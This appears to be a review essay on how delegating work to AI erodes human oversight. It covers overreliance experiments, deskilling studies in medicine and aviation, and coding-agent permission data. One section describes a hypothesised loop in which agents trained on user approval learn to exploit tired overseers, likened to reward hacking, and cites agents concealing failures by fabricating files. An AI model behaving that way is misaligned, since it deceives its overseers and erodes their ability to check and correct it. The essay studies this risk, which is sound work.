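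Deskilling is the hardest of these to separate from the threshold. Lin and colleagues say that doctors need not be able to diagnose patients without AI. But they also want doctors to be able to list possible diagnoses, and they propose testing whether doctors can do so unaided. Making that list is a large part of diagnosing a patient. In medicine, at least, the understanding that oversight requires may be close to the skill people hoped to hand over to AI.

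Lin and colleagues expect a sudden collapse because the loss of understanding stays hidden while the AI works well. Software passes its tests, reports look plausible, and people who understand less and less still appear competent. When something unusual happens, someone has to work out which assumption failed or which evidence contradicts the recommendation. Many small losses that had made no visible difference then matter all at once. Lin and colleagues think more accurate AI does not remove the problem, because when failures are rare, people get less practice at handling them and fewer chances to discover what they have forgotten.

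This explains why people might discover the loss suddenly, but not why their ability to oversee would disappear suddenly. Suppose that handling an anomaly takes a certain level of understanding, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that an overseer can handle anything at or below their own level. If anomalies are spread evenly over the scale, the share an overseer can handle falls steadily from 80 percent to 60 percent as their understanding slips from 80 to 60. If nearly all anomalies require between 65 and 70, an overseer who slips from 80 to 70 can still handle nearly all of them, but loses the ability to handle most of them by the time they fall below 65. Lin and colleagues need something like the second pattern. Wentworth expects something closer to the first, since he thinks each bit of additional understanding makes a client somewhat better.

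Nobody has tested which pattern is right. Lin and colleagues propose the threshold but don't measure it, and their graph of understanding falling below it as delegation increases is an illustration rather than a plot of data. They suggest ways to look for the threshold, such as planting a bug in a program and asking the developer responsible for the program to diagnose it without AI. They leave the question of which abilities decline under which kinds of assistance to future research.

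Even without a measured threshold, the proposal helps decide who is to blame. Lin and colleagues argue that an institution should not hold people responsible for checking a system if their job prevents them from understanding what they approve. The institution should instead redesign the system, change the role, or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

### Tired overseers and the models they train

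Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. Over a few hours, a user who keeps answering permission prompts stops reading them closely. Over a longer period, the user does less of the underlying work and becomes worse at judging it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a problem.

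The phrase combines two claims that need different evidence. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays, not people whose job is to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues have a reason to combine the claims, since the user of an agent is normally also its overseer. But a professional reviewer who still did the work by hand every week might get tired without losing any skill.

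Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired overseers could make the models themselves harder to oversee. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 10 have a serious fault. An alert user rejects 8 of the faulty plans and approves the other 92 plans. A tired user rejects only 2 faulty plans and approves the other 98. The agent appears to have improved, but the quality of its plans hasn't changed, and the tired user has approved 8 faulty plans instead of 2.

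If the developer then trains the agent to produce more of what users approve, the agent may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so users approve even more quickly, and the next round of training uses even worse information. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers treat approval as a sign of good work even when it no longer is one. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Here the model does so by exploiting the fatigue of the people who score its work.

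Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures its users are unlikely to notice. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. This research makes parts of the loop plausible, but they present the whole loop as a possibility and do not measure it in any deployed agent. The loop would be weaker if developers filtered out hasty approvals or compared them with independent reviews. If it occurs, delegation is a more serious problem than the argument's three premises suggest, because models would become harder to judge while people became worse at judging them.

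### Whether better-aligned models would still need overseers

One objection is that the problem is temporary, because models will do what people want, without close supervision, once developers get better at training them on people's preferences. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They doubt that a perfect agent is realistic or even desirable, since an agent that adapts to many people will face conflicting needs. They also argue that developers cannot rely on preference training to repair weak oversight, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers, including ones that make them less sceptical. They would accept such training as part of the solution if developers checked users' approvals against independent measures of how well those users were overseeing the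 model.

Their point about current laws shows only that people have to oversee today's models, not that they would have to oversee an aligned one. A stronger reply is that someone has to establish that a model is aligned before everyone else can stop overseeing it, and establishing this is a form of oversight. Carlsmith notes that making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual work because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one assessment of the risk. People could then stop checking the model's everyday work, but only if someone understood the evidence for trusting it.

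An aligned model would also need someone to tell it what to do, although it could help them decide. If asked for the seven perpendicular lines, it would probably ask what the drawing was for and suggest something possible. The client would not have to learn any geometry but would still need to know what the drawing was for.

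## Whether people check what models give them

Oversight depends on people's checking habits as well as their knowledge. A person who understands a task can still approve a bad result if they haven't read the report. An analyst who knows how an early export distorts hospital returns will miss the distortion if they only glance at the chart.

### Overreliance and underreliance

To rely on an output is to accept it and act on it. Whether that is a mistake depends on the output:

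| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Researchers can measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and underreliance as the share of right outputs that they reject. The overall approval rate measures neither. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 100 commands, three of them dangerous, and two users each approve 97. If one refuses the three dangerous commands and the other refuses three harmless ones, the first user's overreliance is 0% and the second's is 100%. Detecting this difference requires knowing which commands were dangerous, so experimenters usually plant the errors themselves.

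Overreliance has several possible causes. An analyst may notice the export date but trust the agent anyway (automation bias), or never open the file because the last twenty reports were fine (complacency). Reminders to be careful might help in both cases, but they wouldn't help an analyst who reads everything and knows too little to see the problem.

People who rely too little on a good model can miss its benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study with written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. This could be because doctors dismissed its correct suggestions or because they did not know what to ask it.

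### Experiments with planted errors

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a tool to help with one's own reasoning, as people do with a calculator. To look for it, they gave people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

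In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

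People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 percent when it was set to answer correctly and 32 percent when it was set to answer incorrectly. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that many people reach unaided. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is better evidence, but it includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot didn't affect accuracy on those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people consulted it.

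Shaw and Nave then tried to change how much people deferred. A 30-second limit made participants less accurate, but they found no reliable sign that it changed how well participants told good advice from bad. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They still followed most of the wrong answers. Because the money and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

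People seem to judge a model's reliability much better when they get feedback on its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. For some participants the model had always been right in earlier conversations, and for others it had always been wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable model 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the always-right model did no better, at 38 percent.

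The questions were hard enough that students in a pretest averaged 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, so the participants had little knowledge to check the model's arguments against. The experiment is more like delegating work you couldn't do yourself than like an expert reviewing a draft. People who delegate such work often get no feedback either. The hospital's managers might not learn for months, if ever, that the fall in returns was spurious.

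Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. Jones and colleagues later found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

Expertise offers some protection against accepting a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 percent for very experienced radiologists. So even specialists doing their own job often accepted wrong suggestions. However, the researchers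 had made up the suggestions, and each was only a category on a standard scale. With a language model, the radiologists could have been given arguments for the answer, but they could also have questioned it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving doctors reasons for an AI's decisions does not consistently reduce automation bias, and can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. It also describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate when the AI gave them wrong recommendations than when they worked without AI.

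Doctors in real clinics may defer less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, which suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if doctors ignored the chatbot or usually agreed with it, and the comparison does not measure how often they would catch its mistakes.

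### Programmers supervising agents

Coding allows a more realistic test, because researchers can plant a fault in a program and see whether the programmer removes it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

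Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent, and advanced programmers 57 percent. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents did not predict success. These results support the premise that correcting a model requires understanding the work, and suggest that practice at using agents does not replace that understanding.

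Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Of the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, most said they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they succeeded. People may therefore have some idea of when they are being less careful than usual, even if they feel equally sure of the result.

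A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants who had just seen the agent's code fail its checks fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. But the second figure comes from six people, and across the whole experiment, participants fixed about the same share of hidden defects before and after seeing a failure. The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. The feedback may have helped, as it did in Jones's experiments, but practice may have helped too.

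### What surveys can and cannot show

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), those who were more confident in generative AI reported less critical thinking when using it.

A survey like this cannot show that the workers actually thought less, or that they made more mistakes as a result. People may trust AI more on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. People are also poor at remembering when their attention lapsed. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom had realized only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Someone who never discovers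 such an error may sincerely but mistakenly report that they check everything.

Wu and colleagues also relied on self-report. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking separately how carefully they review the code an agent writes and how closely they look at the actions it proposes, such as deleting files or reading passwords. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 percent, which is not significantly different. An action can do damage without leaving a trace in the code, so careful code review would not reveal it.

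Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The difference remained after they adjusted for how long and how often the developers had used agents. Hearing about such problems probably does not make developers careless, but it is clearly not enough to make them review actions closely.

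Supervision is also tiring. Most of the developers (83 percent) said agents reduced their workload, but 59 percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. And 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Usage data shows what people do without relying on their memories, and Anthropic has published some for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users auto-approve all of the agent's actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners.

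This could be a sensible change in how users oversee the agent. A user who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they turn the permission prompts off, interrupting is the main way to stop it. The rise in interruptions suggests experienced users are still watching at least some of the time. It does not show that they are watching as closely as before, because they may also be giving the agent harder tasks, on which more goes wrong.

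Giving up permission prompts may not weaken oversight much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them. That figure could reflect careful users and mostly harmless commands, so Anthropic ran a test. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

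Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Still, one would expect a decline over a session as people get tired of clicking. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check misses 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

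People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. A plan is easier to judge than an isolated command because it is about what the user wants. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in about 400,000 sessions, users made around 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

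Users needed to know the subject to steer the agent well. Sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users at an intermediate level or above. But a model judged users' expertise partly by what they asked the agent to verify and who corrected whom, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from how expertise was measured. Verified success also often meant that the code had passed its tests, and in Dissanayake's experiment the tests caught none of the hidden defects.

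Some developers have replaced the prompts with other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent while still configuring it and planning the work. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers had one agent review another's code over several rounds before reading it themselves, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors."

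Many others do not seem to have replaced the prompts with anything. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated in other ways, and found none. These developers tended to approve more actions without looking closely and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. It is reasonable for users to turn off prompts they no longer read, but they have changed their method of checking only if they check something else instead.

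### When checking stops paying

According to *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning* (Varone, Bolici and Crowston, 2026), whether people check what models give them depends on the person, the task, the system's design and their organization. In the paper's early interviews with 16 people who use AI to write research software, one said that they read the code only when the results look wrong. Even a perfectly rational person could do this.

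Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, a missed error takes 300 minutes to fix later, and the checker catches 80 percent of errors. If 10 percent of the model's outputs contain an error, a check saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 300 = 24 minutes on average, well over the 10 minutes it takes. If a better model makes errors in only 4 percent of its outputs, a check saves 9.6 minutes on average, slightly less than it takes. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 4.2 percent.

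More errors can therefore get through with the better model. In 100 outputs from the worse model, the checker catches 8 of the 10 errors, so 2 get through. Nobody checks the better model's outputs, so all 4 errors in 100 outputs reach whoever uses the work, twice as many as before. Stopping the checks is still the right decision on these numbers, because the total time lost to checking and errors falls from 1,600 minutes to 1,200.

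Losing skill has a similar effect. If the checker catches only 30 percent of errors, a check saves just 9 minutes, even at the original error rate of 10 percent. The checker then has a good reason to stop checking, and if they do, all 10 errors get through. Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skill when they hand work over. If so, each check becomes less useful, and people who check less also get less practice.

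The calculation assumes that people know the error rate. Someone who has stopped checking has little way to learn that the rate has risen, as it might when they start giving the model a new kind of task. The calculation also assumes that the person checking loses all the time an error wastes. If an analyst loses only 100 of the 300 minutes and the hospital's other staff lose the rest, a check at the 10 percent error rate takes the analyst 10 minutes and saves them only 8, though it saves the hospital as a whole 24.

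Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model around this conflict of interest. A worker chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, weighing the value of success to them against their own effort. The employer usually gains more from success and bears only part of the cost of the worker's effort. Harder checking catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task by hand. The chance that a delegated task succeeds is then

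*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*,

where *a* is the chance that the AI gets it right, *c* is the share of its errors that the worker catches, and *w* is the chance that the worker gets it right by hand.

In the basic version, each additional task a worker delegates brings the same benefit or loss, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. This leaves three ways of working: doing the tasks by hand, delegating them and checking the results, or delegating them and accepting the results unchecked. A tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one to another.

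In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. For a worker who is bad at checking, doing the task by hand is worth an extra 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units. They do it by hand if it takes 1.3 units of effort, but if it takes 1.5, they give the whole task to the AI and don't check its work. The employer then loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 units and gets back less than half a unit in saved effort.

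Workers who get better at checking can also produce worse results. Suppose the task takes 1.25 units of effort, so that a worker who is bad at checking does it by hand. As their checking improves, delegating and checking eventually becomes slightly more attractive than doing the task themselves. With the paper's numbers, they catch only about 22 percent of the AI's errors at that point, and their success rate drops from 75 to about 71 percent. The worker is no worse off because they save effort, but the employer gets worse results. The employer benefits only if the worker's checking improves well beyond that point.

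Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data, using one doctor's diagnoses of 38 cases from X-rays. The doctor matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions in 45 percent of cases when working alone and 39 percent with an AI, but took about a third less time with the AI. The AI alone matched the labels in 37 percent of cases. In the model's terms, the doctor caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors.

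Nobody in the model is lazy, biased or mistaken about how good the AI is. When Huang and colleagues let workers overestimate the AI, workers delegate too much over a wider range of abilities. In this model, behaviour changes suddenly while ability changes smoothly, whereas Lin and colleagues expect understanding to collapse at a threshold. The sudden shifts depend more on the model's assumptions than the excessive delegation does. If each additional bit of delegation burdens the worker more than the last, workers delegate only part of their work, and the shift becomes gradual.

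## Whether experienced people lose skills they hand over

A checker who gets worse at catching errors has less reason to keep checking, so it matters whether people get worse at work they hand over. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, from never acquiring the skill and from acquiring a flawed version that is mistaken for the real skill. Any of the three could explain why someone does badly without a tool, so a single test cannot show deskilling.

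To show that experienced people lose skills they hand over to an AI tool, researchers would have to test the same people without the tool before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. Suppose doctors find growths in 30 of every 100 patients before they get an AI tool, and in 25 of every 100 when they work without it a year later. If doctors at a hospital that never bought the tool also went from 30 to 25, the tool is probably not the cause. Testing people while they use the tool would not work, because its help would hide any loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people scored higher while using AI than they did afterwards on their own.

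### Doctors looking for growths

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, they used the tool only on some days, chosen at random.

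The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

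The study tested the same doctors without the tool before and after they started using it, but it lacked the other half of what the standard requires, a comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. Other things also changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The researchers had no records of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have settled this.

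The patients may also have changed. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so Budzyń and colleagues argue that the detection rate should have gone up. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of all patients. Even on days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found with no tool a few months earlier, although this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials of such tools exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors working without AI in those trials have already got worse. But the figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

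Much of the fall also came from a few doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop that could easily be chance. People who have had an unusually good three months also tend to do worse in the next three, even if nothing else changes. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

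Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that the study's other measures of detection did not decline significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weak for one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per examination. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, as the detection rate did, and only narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not fall at all, so if the doctors were missing more growths, these were probably the less dangerous ones.

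Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues give a similar explanation, that doctors who are used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. Effects like this can appear within minutes. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people worked on 11 fraction problems with a model's help and then did three more without it, while 318 others did all 14 alone. Losing the model made people less persistent and less accurate, although they could hardly have forgotten how fractions work so quickly.

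In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors' skills had shifted. A doctor with a dependable tool may watch each image less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, or on deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two of the study's other researchers described it as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

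A relevant trial appeared in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, not adenomas, so only the changes are comparable with the Polish results:

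| | Before AI | Period of AI use, tool on | Period of AI use, tool off | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Poland, 19 experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| **Norway, 6 experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| **Norway, 7 less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, and suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors had probably changed their habits rather than lost a skill.

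The Norwegian trial is reassuring but does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The tool did not help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had nearly two years of extra practice by the last period, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

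Okumura and colleagues in Japan found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall over three years of AI use, and that those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than AI use.

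The tools in these studies detect shapes in images. They are not language models and do not reason about a patient or explain anything. People are probably tempted to search less carefully whenever something else is searching too, and an analyst reading a model's report may feel this as much as a doctor watching a screen. But we cannot infer the size of the effect for language models from these studies. Language models can take over much more of a job than spotting growths, so people could lose more skill, but they can also question a model and learn from its answers.

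### Pilots flying without automation

Older research on pilots distinguishes manual skills from thinking skills. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments, had them stop flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, but they became significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing abnormal situations.

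Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, investigated whether pilots who fly regularly but let automation do much of the work lose their manual flying skills. They tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots how to move the controls) turned off. The pilots still flew fairly well without either. On the way to the airport they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 1 of 48 when the autopilot was flying, and strayed off course only once.

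The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment. But 7 of the 16 misplaced the point where they had to break off the landing, 3 descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Pilots made the serious mistakes when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

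The researchers also turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true height, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator failed, 15 noticed but only 9 diagnosed the problem. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 worked out what was wrong, but 15 also slowed down enough to set off the stall warning. Oversight also requires people to notice problems, interpret them and intervene, and these pilots were much better at noticing than at the other two. Testing only whether they noticed a problem would therefore have overstated how well prepared they were.

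Pilots whose thoughts drifted more from the flight made more navigation errors and had more trouble with the false airspeed readings. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who keep following what the automation does may preserve their thinking skills, while those who let their minds wander lose them. This is plausible, but the pilots whose minds wandered may always have been less attentive. The study tested each pilot only once, without a comparison group, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost. The case that pilots forgot skills is strongest for navigation, because all 16 said they had trained thoroughly on the older equipment and none said they still practised with it.

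Manual skills can fade too. Casner and colleagues describe their pilots as somewhat rusty, and say that Ebbatson and colleagues observed the same thing in a 2010 study of airline pilots' recent flying experience and aircraft handling. *Flying the Needles* compares short-haul pilots with long-haul pilots, who get less practice at flying by hand. The long-haul pilots followed the landing path less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups might already have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a long career does not protect a skill that someone has stopped using.

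### Professionals using language models

There is little evidence that language models have made experienced people worse at their jobs. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a survey of the research for *Nature*, Lenharo (2026) concludes that the early results are "not good". Besides the Polish study, the survey relies mainly on an experiment with software engineers and a study of accountants. The engineers who used an AI assistant for a basic coding task scored 50 percent on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who did not. This shows that the engineers who used the assistant learned less from the task, but not that they lost anything they already knew. The accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when it was gone they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That is much better evidence of deskilling, but their system did not use AI.

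Reviews of particular professions have found little more evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. For software engineers, Margondai and colleagues found industry data and self-reports, but no evidence that AI had caused a loss of skill.

An experiment with patent lawyers comes closest to a proper test. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that Autor and colleagues gave some practising lawyers AI help with drafting during a three-month experiment and later tested them on a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or poorly, perhaps because AI helped some of them learn and did the work for others. Three months may be too short for a loss of skill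 to appear, however, since the accountants' loss was seen after more than ten years.

Yao also describes a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes stopped working. When it did, employees who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. But they had also had more time to learn the job, and speed is only part of doing it well.

The results for programmers look worse. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarizes a study by Sankaranarayanan in which people built software with AI and then had to maintain it without AI. Those who had used AI without restrictions failed 77 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those whose use was more structured, although the groups had been equally productive when building the software. Since both groups had used AI, the difference does not show that AI made anyone a worse programmer.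 The unrestricted group may just not have known their program well enough. That would still be a problem for oversight, because even programmers who have kept all their skills cannot safely change a program they don't understand.

Worrying about losing skills is not evidence of having lost them. Lenharo cites a survey of American healthcare workers in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians were concerned that relying too much on AI would make them lose skills. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports "skill erosion" after asking participants three times during the study how confident they were in solving problems and checking answers. Confidence can fall without any loss of ability, for instance because people now compare themselves with a very good model. People can also lose ability without noticing, so an absence of worry would not show that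 their skills were intact.

### Doing a task and judging it

Getting worse at a task matters for oversight if people also get worse at judging it. A direct test would have people look for planted faults in finished work before and after months of delegating that kind of work. None of these experiments with language models did this, so any answer has to be inferred partly from the abilities that each kind of judging requires.

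A retired surgeon whose hands are too unsteady to operate can still see that a colleague is about to cut an artery, because a tremor does not affect knowledge of anatomy or of how operations go wrong. Casner's pilots showed the opposite pattern, keeping most of their manual skill but not of their thinking skill. The surgeon's knowledge can also fade or go out of date. Ten years into retirement, the surgeon may not recognize a mistake in a technique that colleagues have adopted since.

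A conductor who has never played the oboe can hear that the oboist is flat, because every rehearsal trains the conductor's ear. The conductor doesn't need to know how to fix the problem, because the oboist does. Someone overseeing a language model is in a similar position if the faults show in the output and the model can correct them once someone points them out. If the model cannot correct a fault, the overseer needs to know how to correct it or find someone who does.

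An editor may write very little and still be an excellent judge of writing, because editing is practice at judging. An editor who has a model mark up the drafts and then approves its changes loses that practice, having handed over the judging as well. Any good editor can see from the page that a paragraph is muddled, but to realize that a reporter should have interviewed someone else, the editor needs an idea of what the reporting should have included, and having done some reporting helps.

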